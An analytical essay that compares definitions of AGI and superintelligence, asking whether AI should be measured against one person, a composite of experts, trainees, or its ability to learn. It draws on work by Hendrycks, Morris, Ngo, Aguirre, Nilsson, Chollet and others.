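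Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, mainly object to the use of benchmarks. Developers can train on them, and systems that do well on them may do worse in slightly different conditions. They extend this objection to the Turing test, which a chatbot called Eugene Goostman reportedly passed by using conversational tricks and exploiting gullible judges. They also accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the original meaning of AGI, which they say was flexible competence in unfamiliar situations.

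Quattrociocchi and colleagues don't discuss whether AI should be compared with one person or many, but some of their evidence depends on the answer. They cite studies from 2023 in which AI could reliably perform only a small share of the tasks in typical occupations, and an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. An individual would also do badly by these measures, since someone without training could do only some of the tasks in most occupations, and no single person raises national productivity by 0.66%. Their other complaints, such as AI's lack of persistent goals and trouble with long projects, are much more relevant, because ordinary people have such goals and finish long projects.

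### Replies that touch the comparison

A few replies do address whom or what AI should be compared with. Several are comments on a philosophy blog post, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). One commenter says that AI is not at the level of peak human intelligence and that someone could reasonably set the bar there. The commenter thus rejects the exclusion argument outright, but gives no reason why most humans should fail a test of human intelligence.

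Another commenter accuses Chen and colleagues of setting the bar low when it suits them. The commenter objects that they excuse the AI from matching both number theorists and physicists because no human has mastered both fields, yet the AI has memory, data and energy that no human has. A human with those resources would presumably do at least as well. The commenter suggests comparing the machine with a human who uses as much energy and space. Current practice, in the commenter's analogy, is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

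Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom Musser interviewed, similarly objects that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than us, would have read far less, and would still learn and reason much better. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who needed a single year. They are right about chess. Energy and reading matter for judging how efficient an AI is, but not for judging whether it can do what a person does. Bach's objection is stronger if the AI's breadth comes from having seen nearly everything, because it might then fail when it meets something new.

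Other critics question which of a person's abilities belong in the comparison. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, yet accuse critics of anthropocentric bias when they object that some of those tasks involve a body. Story finds this puzzling because the definition is itself anthropocentric. A disembodied alien might be intelligent without meeting a definition based on human tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, calls human-level intelligence a grab bag of abilities, so the answer to the question in the title of Chen and colleagues' article may be yes in one sense and no in another.

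### Excusing one gap at a time

Story's complaint concerns one ability, but the article treats several in much the same way. The passages quoted by Daily Nous and its commenters include these comparisons: LLMs have no body, but Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech; they don't act unprompted, but neither did the Oracle of Delphi; they assert falsehoods, but people have false memories; and they learn slowly, but so might a chess master.

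Each of these answers has some merit, but each relies on a different person, and the individual standard requires the same person throughout. Excusing gaps one at a time requires only that, in the notation used earlier, for every domain d there is some person i with AI(d) ≥ x(i,d), and that person can differ between domains. The AI then has to reach only the minimum of x(i,d) in each domain. This is also a composite, but of the worst human scores instead of the best.

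In the invented scores from the first section, the AI scored 75 in law, medicine and programming, and 10 in remembering last week's work. If we add E, a lawyer with severe amnesia who scores 80, 45 and 40 in the three professions and 5 in remembering, then in each domain the AI beats somebody. It beats B in law, A in medicine and programming, and E in remembering. But it doesn't match any single person in all four domains, because E beats it in law and the others beat it in remembering.

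Even if a system can be generally intelligent without a body, or without autonomy, a system that lacks both might not be. Chen and colleagues' answers to objections therefore carry less weight together than they do one by one. This doesn't refute their argument, because their positive case is the evidence at the Turing-test and expert levels.

### The well-educated adult

Hendrycks and colleagues also compare AI with one person, a well-educated adult, but they do so by going through a list of abilities. The table shows the scores they published for each ability in October 2025.

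| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The storage tasks, on which both models scored zero, include recalling the name of someone you met yesterday, the ending of a novel draft you read the day before, or a grocery list. In retrieval, which is accessing knowledge one already has, both models earned their four points for fluency, such as listing many uses for a pencil, and none of the four available for avoiding invented facts. In speed, both could read, write and do simple arithmetic quickly, but scored nothing on the other seven tasks,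 which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-5's 30-point gain over GPT-4 came entirely from the seven abilities other than these three.

There seem to be no comparable scores for newer models. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. In the 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expects GPT-5.4 with suitable software around it to do better, especially on memory, but strongly doubts it would reach 100%.

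GPT-6 Astra has impressive results on other tests. AGI Society cites 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath, as reported by OpenAI, and 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, as measured by ARC Prize, which runs that test. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI has to work out the goals and rules of unfamiliar environments. Neither result would add much to the total under this definition. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and was missing only three points in on-the-spot reasoning, so an AI that improved on GPT-5 in these two abilities alone could score at most 60. The remaining points depend on abilities such as memory and vision. AGI Society notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

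### Why two individual standards disagree

Chen and colleagues conclude that current LLMs are AGI, while Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 is a little over halfway there. Both reject a composite of experts as the standard, so their disagreement must come from something else. It may come partly from timing, since Chen and colleagues wrote about the models of early 2026 and Hendrycks and colleagues about GPT-5. But most of it seems to come from which abilities each group includes and how it treats a missing ability.

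According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues describe breadth as ability across domains such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks. The closest items on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of ten abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and on-the-spot reasoning. GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for these four, or 90%, and 21 of the 60 points for the other six, or 35%. If the list had included only the first four, Hendrycks and colleagues would have reported something close to AGI.

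The gap between these two figures is large partly because people find much of the second group easy. Lists of intellectual achievements and lists of paid work both leave out remembering yesterday's conversation because it is easy for people.

The two groups also treat gaps differently. Chen and colleagues think any exact threshold is arbitrary and that evidence accumulates, so they consider a gap one factor among many. Hendrycks and colleagues equate AGI with a full score, so a single gap rules it out.

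Comparing AI with a different person would not make the two verdicts agree. If that person were an adult who had left school at fourteen, GPT-5 would be further ahead in mathematics and writing but still behind in remembering what happened yesterday. Lowering the standard this way doesn't help because almost everybody would still outperform GPT-5 in its weak areas, and it is already ahead of most people in its strong ones.

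Todd lists several such weaknesses in models of early 2026. He thinks nearly anyone could do better than those models on a project lasting several days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. The models were also worse than nearly everyone at navigating visually, dealing with scammers, and learning from experience over more than about a week. Newer models may have closed some of these gaps, but an AI with even one of them would not match an ordinary person at everything.

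### Does a full score describe one person?

The well-educated adult may not be a real individual either. Todd takes a score of 100% to represent the human level, but Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested dimensions, and they add that "well-educated" does not mean having a college degree. Their results tables list two models and no people, so it is unclear how many adults would score 100%.

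Some of the sample questions suggest that few would. They ask about the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and the value of a constant that makes an integral equal 1. Together, a chemist, a political scientist, an art historian and an engineer could answer them. The general knowledge category covers things that most educated people know or are likely to have been exposed to, but someone who was exposed to a fact at school may not remember it at forty.

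Visual processing includes three points for producing images and short videos, and one sample task is a short video of somebody typing. Many adults could film this, but very few could animate it by hand. This part of the test seems to have been written with AI systems in mind, and a person would need an animator's skills to get a full score.

The number of people who would meet the standard depends on how common each ability is. If 99% of well-educated adults have each of the ten abilities, at least 90% have all ten, and the standard describes a typical educated person. If only 90% have each ability, the share with all ten could be much lower. It would be about 60% under the one-factor model from the previous section, with a correlation of 0.5.

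The tables of results also divide the ten abilities into 47 scored parts. If 99% of educated adults could get full marks on any given part, this would guarantee only that at least 53% could get full marks on all 47. A long list of very common abilities can therefore be a demanding test. A full score is probably rarer than its description as one adult's ability implies, but it falls far short of the combined abilities of the best specialists, since nothing on the list requires a surgeon's or a patent lawyer's training.

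The exclusion argument also applies to Hendrycks and colleagues. If most educated adults would score 85 or 90, a full score can't be necessary for general intelligence in people, and requiring it of an AI needs some other justification. Testing a few hundred adults on the same tasks would settle what score to require. GPT-5 would still fall short, because it lost most of its points on things that nearly every adult can do.

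### Can expertise make up for a missing ability?

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, which is limited by its weakest component. Their total score doesn't work this way. It is a sum, so in any total below 100, a point in mathematics can make up for a missing point in memory. If the score were instead the lowest of the ten abilities, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, and the score wouldn't show the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead, since an AI with 90% overall and nothing in long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

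"A Definition of AGI" describes workarounds that make an AI look more general than it is, which it calls "capability contortions". A long context window, which lets a model take in a large amount of text at once, can stand in for long-term memory, and web search can stand in for reliable recall. The paper describes using long context windows this way as expensive, inefficient and bound to fail on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience.

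Under the individual standard as defined earlier, an AI can compensate for a weakness by doing the same task another way, but not by doing a different task. For example, an AI can remember what you told it last week by keeping good notes. Someone who judges by behavior has no reason to object to this, because people keep notes too. But an AI that forgets what you told it can't make up for that by solving differential equations.

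There is a good objection to being this strict. David Duffy, another commenter on Daily Nous, compares LLMs to people with neurological deficits, such as the memory loss of Korsakoff's syndrome, and doesn't think such deficits take away anyone's general intelligence. He is surely right about the people. A historian who could no longer form new memories could still follow an argument and write a fine paragraph, and it would be absurd to say she had lost her general intelligence.

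But Chen and colleagues defined AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, and the historian had lost that ability. She couldn't take over a project on Monday and continue it alone on Thursday, learn the names of new colleagues, or notice that a student had made the same mistake last month. Much ordinary mental work depends on remembering the previous day. An AI with the same abilities and limits might deserve to be called intelligent, even generally intelligent, but it wouldn't meet Chen and colleagues' definition of AGI.

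## The argument for measuring AI against many experts together

Hospital managers, defense ministries and trade unions usually want to know whose work a machine can take over. The main argument for the composite standard starts from this question and can be called the workforce argument. One person is a natural comparison when the question is instead whether a machine has general intelligence.

1. AGI matters as a milestone because of its effects on work, research and security.
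2. Those effects depend on whether AI can replace whoever now does each task, and that person is usually a specialist.
3. Developers can copy one AI system into every post at once.
4. The right comparison is therefore with the specialists together.

Someone who accepts this argument can agree that an AI might be generally intelligent and still not match many experts together. They think governments and workers need advance warning of something else, closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues call "economy-level AI".

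Most parts of this argument appear in Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He writes that large technology companies see AGI as a way to replace workers largely or entirely, and so to gain a large share of the world's economic output, which he puts at $100 trillion a year. A company with that aim needs a machine that can do the jobs it now pays people for, and one that matches a single well-read adult would be of little use to it.

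### Definitions that change the human with the task

The idea of testing one machine against several specialists is older than most current definitions of AGI. Feigenbaum (2003), in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence*, drew on decades of work on expert systems, which are programs that rival human specialists in one narrow area. He had concluded that knowledge of a field matters far more than reasoning power. He gave the example of his neighbors at Stanford. The mathematicians were among the most powerful reasoners in the world, but in a medical emergency he would have asked to be rushed to the doctors at the medical school.

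He proposed a variant of the Turing test in which the organizers choose three fields, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the machine competes with a member of the US National Academies, and another member from the same field acts as the judge, questioning both without knowing which is which. The machine succeeds in a field if the judge can't reliably pick out the human colleague.

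In Feigenbaum's test, the machine faces a different elite scientist in each of three fields but has to fool only one of the three judges, so a system that knew only molecular biology could pass. A composite standard would require success in all three fields. Feigenbaum also let the organizers restrict the conversation to technical jargon, so that the machine wouldn't need a full command of ordinary language. Both choices suited his purpose, which was to test depth and leave breadth to Turing's original version.

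Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) require breadth in their Levels of AGI scale, which rates a general system by the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

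This rule sets a much higher standard for rare skills. Suppose that 1% of adults can program, and that all of them program better than anyone in the other 99%. An AI at the 50th percentile of programmers is then worse than only 0.5% of adults, which puts it at the 99.5th percentile of all adults. For recognizing a friend's face, which nearly everyone can do, the two percentiles are almost the same. "Competent AGI" therefore refers to a typical specialist in each field, as does Müller and Bostrom's "typical human".

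It is easy to forget that the levels of AGI defined by Morris and colleagues compare AI with people who have the relevant skill. They themselves rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator, as Expert because its images are better than most people could draw, but most people can't draw. Genewein and colleagues describe AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, and then identify it with Competent AGI. Competent AGI must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, which hardly any single human could do, so the two descriptions fit very different machines.

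In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) adds a time limit to the comparison with experts. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI has to beat them at recognizing objects in images, and a 1-hour AGI has to beat them at diagnosing patients or giving legal opinions. A 1-month AGI must also beat them at founding a startup or writing an operating system. Ngo compares AI with experts because most people have so little experience of most tasks that, in his view, beating most humans at chess or coding isn't well defined.

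He also distinguishes having a better average across domains from beating the best human in each one. When he predicted that by the end of 2025, AI would beat any human at writing plans across many domains, he explained that he meant a better average, for example over all the businesses that have hired the consulting firm McKinsey. The AI in the invented table from the first section had a higher average than anyone, although it lost to a specialist in every field.

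Aguirre's "full" AGI is the most demanding of these definitions. Besides matching top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, it must learn new skills, transfer its abilities to new domains, and work without oversight. He describes it as ten outstanding people wrapped into one, and adds that it never tires and works for less than the minimum wage.

He places two weaker grades below full AGI, "human-competitive" and "expert-competitive" AI. In the text he describes human-competitive AI as working at the level of a typical professional, but in his table he puts it at "average human level". If that means the average member of the public, these are very different standards.

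### Which specialist?

The second premise is that AI must be able to replace the person who now does the task. That person is usually competent, but not the best in the world. A firm that needs a contract checked hires a lawyer it can afford, and an AI as good as that lawyer could do the work instead. In Aguirre's terms, expert-competitive AI would already do independent, economically valuable work and rarely make silly mistakes. For most jobs, then, the workforce argument supports measuring AI against a composite of typical professionals, and gives no reason to require AI to match the top ones.

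A low price may lower the required standard further. If an AI costs a hundredth of what a lawyer charges, some clients will accept slightly worse advice. An AI well below the professional median also helps people who would otherwise have no specialist at all, such as a tenant who would sign a lease unread or the residents of a village without a doctor.

The best specialists matter more in research and security, where one exceptional result can outweigh many ordinary ones. A thousand competent mathematicians may all fail to prove a theorem that one brilliant colleague can prove. A machine that matches the typical attacker may not get through a bank's defenses, but one that matches the best probably will. Aguirre's high bar therefore fits some of the effects that make AGI important, but not the loss of ordinary jobs.

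### What copying adds

Training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first, but copying an AI takes only storage and the computing power to run the copy. Genewein and colleagues point out that the copy includes everything the original has stored in memory. They suggest that developers could train a specialist version, start as many copies as demand requires, and stop them later without losing anything.

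This difference between people and AI makes building an AI that matches even one kind of specialist much more significant than hiring one. Keep the Future Human gives the example of a research hospital where an AGI reads all the incoming patient data, suggests diagnoses, manages clinical trials and schedules the staff. It matches or exceeds the hospital's top specialists in each area, and it can do the same for several hospitals at once.

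But copies are no more skilled than the original. A million copies of D, the generalist in the invented table, would still score 60 in law, so they couldn't help a client who needs A's 90. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. If one doctor misses a rare disease, the next may catch it, but a second copy of the same AI will probably miss it too. A million copies of an AI as good as the median doctor may therefore be less useful than a million different doctors.

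The argument also doesn't require a single system. A law firm and a hospital don't need to use the same AI, and if ten thousand narrow programs together filled every post, just as many jobs would be lost as if one system did. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, doubt that humans are truly general and argue that AI should specialize too. They would replace AGI as a goal with AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do. Anyone who cares only about effects on the workforce has to take this proposal seriously, because those effects depend on what all available AI systems can do together.

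*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of specialized experts would itself be general intelligence. According to the paper, human experts such as the chess champion Garry Kasparov succeed by accumulating a huge number of patterns specific to their field. If we call that intelligence in people, then to be consistent we should also call it intelligence in machines built the same way.

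This is a good argument that each island in the archipelago is intelligent, but it doesn't show that the islands together are general. That depends on what happens to problems that belong to several islands or to none. The medical records system from the first section, for example, needs law, medicine and programming at once. If three excellent programs each covered one field but couldn't exchange information, somebody would still have to notice that the privacy rules made the doctors' preferred design illegal.

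### Large effects before AI matches every specialist

If AGI matters because of its effects, it also matters when those effects arrive. Some could arrive long before AI matches specialists in every field. The clearest case is AI research, which an AI could do as well as human researchers without knowing any medicine or contract law. Aguirre regards AI reaching that level as a critical threshold, likely to lead to runaway progress.

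Genewein and colleagues describe how better AI could speed up research, which would produce better AI and allow more of it to run, so the growth rate itself could rise. They also note that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption, because real systems usually run into limits that slow their growth. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but it doesn't depend on whether the same AI could replace a surgeon.

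Even today's AI abilities might have large effects if they become cheap. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of four each year. A task that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Their recent examples of what AI can do include translating a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and finding and drafting fixes for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. The price estimate assumes that current trends last for a decade, and Genewein and colleagues warn that the most useful systems may need far more computing power. Still, if anyone with $1,000 could use AI to do even just these things, it would matter a great deal for security.

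A single ability can also be dangerous on its own. Morris and colleagues worry about an AI that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethical reasoning. They match OpenAI's definition of AGI, outperforming humans at most valuable work, to the Exceptional level of their scale. But they expect job displacement as early as the Expert level, and think that Competent AGI might already bring rapid social change.

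Comparing AI with workers shows what effects it could have, while measuring its revenue shows only the effects it has already had. Aguirre mentions leaked documents which reportedly show that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion. But revenue doesn't measure generality. A very good advertising program could earn that much without being general, and a very capable system might earn nothing if regulators kept it off the market. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a definition should depend on what a system could do, not on whether anyone has deployed it.

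The best reply on behalf of the composite standard is that automating the last few tasks has a disproportionate effect on speed. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work almost instantly. The project now takes 10 days, a tenfold speedup. If AI then learns to do another 9 days' worth, the project takes one day, which is another tenfold speedup. As long as any step needs a person, that person limits the pace. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect the remaining human tasks to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

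AI can have effects before it matches every specialist, but one large effect requires it to match them all. A project can run without people, at whatever speed the computers allow, only when AI can do every cognitive task in it.

### The parts of a job that nobody tests

The same reasoning creates a problem for the usual way of testing AI against specialists. An accountant's exam covers tax law and bookkeeping, but her job also involves remembering what a client said last month, noticing that he seems nervous about a particular invoice, and knowing when to call a lawyer. An AI that can't do these things may pass the exam and still not replace her.

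Morris and colleagues want tests of AGI to cover some of these abilities, including learning new skills, knowing when to ask for help, and understanding what other people think. They suggest that an AI may need to be strong in such abilities to work well as an autonomous agent. Aguirre's definition also covers them, since it includes essentially all cognitive tasks and requires autonomy. Tests miss these abilities only when testers reduce such a definition to a list of professional skills.

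People also know things about their own jobs that no outside specialist knows. A commenter on Ngo's post describes spending a month or two designing an unusual lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. By then, he could immediately say how any change would affect its performance, although nothing quite like it existed on the internet. In his view, comparing AI with an expert who has one second to answer ignores the months of thinking behind the answer.

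Ngo replies that it is unfair to quiz an AI on exactly what one expert has been studying, and that the fair test is to give it the month-long design task, which he would expect only a 1-month AGI to do well. Ngo is right about how to test ability fairly. But the lidar company already employs someone who has spent the month, and an AI would have to catch up with that person before it could replace them.

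### Is a composite of the best already superintelligence?

If an AI had every ability that a job requires and equaled the best human in every domain, some people would call it AGI and others would call it superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Wikipedia). Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, similarly requires an AI to perform better than all humans by a significant margin in every cognitive domain, except those where perfect play is possible. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the machine only has to play perfectly, because nobody can beat a careful adult.

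Both require more than equaling or barely beating the best humans. Aguirre instead requires superintelligence to outperform collective human expertise, and writes that dealing with it would be like negotiating with a more advanced civilization.

Genewein and colleagues draw a similar line and make it more concrete. By their definition, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence, and they place it between AGI and ASI as they define them.

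Ngo's framework covers all of these thresholds. He defines a (t,n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of n humans who work together on a task for time t. With n = 1, it must beat the best individual at each task, so it is slightly better than a composite of the best people. With larger n, it must beat a team. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would outperform all of humanity working together for a year.

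To see how much the choice matters, suppose these three domains represent all domains, and an AI scores 91 in law, 86 in medicine and 96 in programming, one point above the invented table's composite of the best in each.

| Definition | What superintelligence must outperform | Does this AI qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every individual human | Yes |
| Bostrom | Humans, by a large margin | No |
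| Yudkowsky | All humans, by a significant margin | No |
| Aguirre | Collective human expertise | Unclear from these scores |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts working for ten years | Unclear from these scores |
| Ngo | All 8 billion people working for a year | Unclear from these scores |

The last three verdicts are unclear because the scores describe individuals and don't measure what a group could achieve. A system that beats the best possible group also beats the best individual, who counts as a group of one. But outperforming every individual doesn't guarantee outperforming a group. An AI could be a better programmer than anyone alive and still take longer to write an operating system than a well-run company with a thousand programmers.

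It might not take longer if there were a thousand copies of it, which is where the third premise applies. Aguirre's "bare baseline" for superintelligence is a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at a hundred times human speed and coordinating very well. Anyone who has built full AGI in his sense already has most of this, and could get much of the rest by running more copies on faster computers. Bostrom calls this possibility collective superintelligence, which the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.

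Getting from a composite of the best experts to superintelligence may therefore depend mostly on hardware and on how well the copies cooperate. If so, Aguirre's full AGI comes very late in the process it is supposed to mark. It is also almost the same as the "artificial superintelligence" of Morris and colleagues. Both have to reach the level of the best human on each task, and the main difference is that the system Morris and colleagues describe has to exceed it.

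## Having a skill and being able to learn it

The comparisons so far have covered only what an AI and people can do on the day of the test, which leaves out much of what makes people seem general. A school-leaver has no profession, but she could become a surgeon, a translator or an engineer. She doesn't have time to train for all three, but on this view she doesn't need to, because her generality lies in what she could learn.

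This gives the composite standard a different meaning. Every specialist was once a beginner, so together specialists show what human beginners can learn. The exclusion argument rejects the composite because no individual has all its skills. Someone who thinks generality is about learning can agree that no one has them all and still use the composite as a list of skills that a general intelligence should be able to learn, one at a time.

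### Any profession, but not every profession

A person can become competent in any one of several domains if none of them takes longer to learn than the time the person has for training. The person can become competent in all of them only if the learning times add up to no more than that.

Suppose there are ten professions, each takes ten years to learn, and someone has forty years to spend. They could learn any one of the professions, but at most four in total, and there are 210 possible sets of four. The time limit T also has to be realistic, because being able to learn to fly an airplane means little if it would take ninety years.

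Some people can learn things that others cannot. Yampolskiy (2020) notes in *Human ≠ AGI* that only a tiny subset of people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics. A composite of the best specialists therefore overstates what any one person could learn, since most people would not become Einstein with any amount of study. A composite of typical professionals is closer but probably still too high. Medical schools select their students, so the median adult with the same training might be a worse doctor than the median doctor.

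In one respect, it is easier to find out what an AI could learn than what a person could. Developers can train one copy of an AI in law and another in surgery, whereas we can only guess what a lawyer would have been like as a surgeon.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints the passage. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the measure of progress is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson took his examples, including receptionist, computer programmer, roofer's helper, paralegal, tour guide and marriage counselor, from America's Job Bank, an online list of more than 1,500 jobs.

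Nilsson expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. He answered that human-level AI could hardly mean anything else, since "humans do all of those things". Foresight Institute notes that an average person could start some of these jobs immediately, while others take specialized training and years of experience. Nilsson's answer is therefore wrong if it means that one person can do all the jobs, but roughly right if it means that a person could learn to do them, at least for most of the list.

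Nilsson did have learning in mind. In the same article, he argued for building general-purpose, educable systems that people could teach to do any job, rather than automating jobs one by one with special-purpose systems. But the fraction of jobs automated doesn't distinguish between these two approaches. His list of jobs includes dishwasher, which a special-purpose machine has largely taken over in many kitchens. A thousand special-purpose machines, each doing a different job, would raise the fraction by as much as one system that had learned all thousand jobs.

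Three years later, in the Stanford lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) listed six approaches that AI researchers had tried. One was to "educate" simple, child-like programs, an idea he traced to Alan Turing. He didn't predict which approach would work.

Ben Goertzel's robot college student test includes learning. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013), a robot has to enroll at a human university, take classes as human students do, and get its degree. *What is AGI?* calls Nilsson's employment test even more demanding, which seems right if a machine has to do all the jobs. But a robot that earned a degree would have shown that it can learn from ordinary teaching, which the employment test doesn't check.

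### Chollet's definition

In 2019, François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence entirely in terms of learning. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his definition of a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how difficult it was to generalize. Priors are what the system starts with, including anything its designers built in. Experience is the practice or data it then gets. Generalization is difficult when the new tasks are very unlike those the system has met before.

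Suppose two people both score 80 on a tax exam. One had never seen a balance sheet before taking 50 hours of lessons, while the other took 500 hours of lessons after ten years as a bookkeeper. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's account the first has shown more intelligence. A program whose programmers wrote in every tax rule might score 95, but it would have shown almost no intelligence, because the programmers did the learning.

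The individual and composite standards, as defined earlier, count only the scores in the 80s and the score of 95. Chollet's measure would reverse the ranking. That reversal is a drawback for the workforce argument, because someone with a complicated tax return wants the person or program with the highest score and doesn't care how long it took to learn. But learning time should matter a lot to anyone who wants to know how the same person or program would do on next year's tax law or in a different line of work.

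Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, seems to go further. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he thinks real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. Taken literally, this excludes the surgeon's twelve years of study, which are all prior training. Improvising and learning are different abilities, and an AI could be good at one and bad at the other.

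### A month of training

A commenter on the LessWrong post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* suggested that an AI would be AGI if it did as well on every task done on a computer as "the median human who has been given one month of training". The commenter's example was chess. Most people don't know the rules, so an AI could match the median person without knowing them either. But we would expect an AGI to reach a rating of about 1,000, which is modest for someone who plays regularly.

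The person gets a separate month for each task, so this standard is still a composite, but of trainees instead of experts. If each of the 1,500 jobs in Nilsson's source took a month to learn, one person would need 125 years to learn them all. Even if only a third of them were computer jobs, learning those would take almost 42 years, which is a whole career.

A month is also plenty of time to learn to process invoices, but far too little for the median adult to learn radiology. One reply to the comment suggests "appropriate training" instead, meaning whatever the task normally requires. This raises the standard in radiology to roughly the level of a typical radiologist, much as in the "Competent AGI" of Morris and colleagues. With no training, the standard falls to the population median. Choosing a training time therefore amounts to choosing a standard between these two.

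In the original proposal, only the human trains, so the AI must already be able to do what a person could learn in a month. The reply lets the AI train too, because no AI could know an organization's classified procedures "from the factory". An AI could pass the original test without being able to learn anything new if it already knew every computer task at a trainee's level, while a very fast learner that started out knowing nothing would fail.

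The post uses "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer, and "weak AGI" for one that reasons as well as people do but might lack long-term memory or the ability to learn as it goes. If generality is the ability to learn, a weak AGI that can't learn as it goes lacks the most important part of it.

### Are people general at all?

Some researchers deny that people can learn almost anything. Yampolskiy calls an agent general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He argues that people fail this test because programs can do things no unaided person could learn to do efficiently, such as estimating what someone's face looks like from their voice or working out a password from the sound of typing.

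He also quotes LeCun's thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts the roughly one million nerve fibers running from each eye to the brain and inserts a device that reconnects them in a random but fixed order. LeCun says that the brain would never learn to see as well, even if this were done in infancy, because its connections are mostly local and rely on neighboring fibers carrying neighboring parts of the image. A learner with no built-in expectation about the order of the fibers would do equally well with either arrangement.

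It is hard to prove that nobody could ever learn something. Yampolskiy suggests estimating how quickly an average person processes information on the task, then showing that 120 years wouldn't be enough to learn it. This makes training time part of the definition of what is learnable.

Yampolskiy's definition is the composite standard with the pool of contributors widened from people to every possible agent. Including every possible machine sets the standard so high that he concludes AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. His point about quantum physics implies that most people aren't general even compared with other people. This use of the word is consistent, but it makes "general" useless for describing what the school-leaver has and a pocket calculator lacks.

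*The Relativity of AGI* also denies that people are general. It argues that even if everyone agreed on a representative human, that person's competence would depend on the mix of tasks. People routinely fail at large-scale arithmetic, which is trivial for machines. On this view, generality exists only relative to a set of tasks, how often each comes up, and a budget of time, memory and practice.

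With the invented scores from the first section, the mix of tasks can change whether the lawyer A or the AI has the higher average. With equal weight on law, medicine and programming, A averages 53.3 and the AI 75. If 80% of the tasks are legal and the rest are split evenly, A averages 79, and the AI still averages 75.

The extreme case is to give every conceivable problem equal weight. Suppose you have seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and have to predict whether the next one is 1 or 0. If both possibilities count equally, no method of prediction beats guessing. The no-free-lunch theorems show more generally that, averaged over all possible problems, every learner does equally well. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet answers that the problems we face in practice are not spread evenly over all possible ones, because our universe has particular laws.

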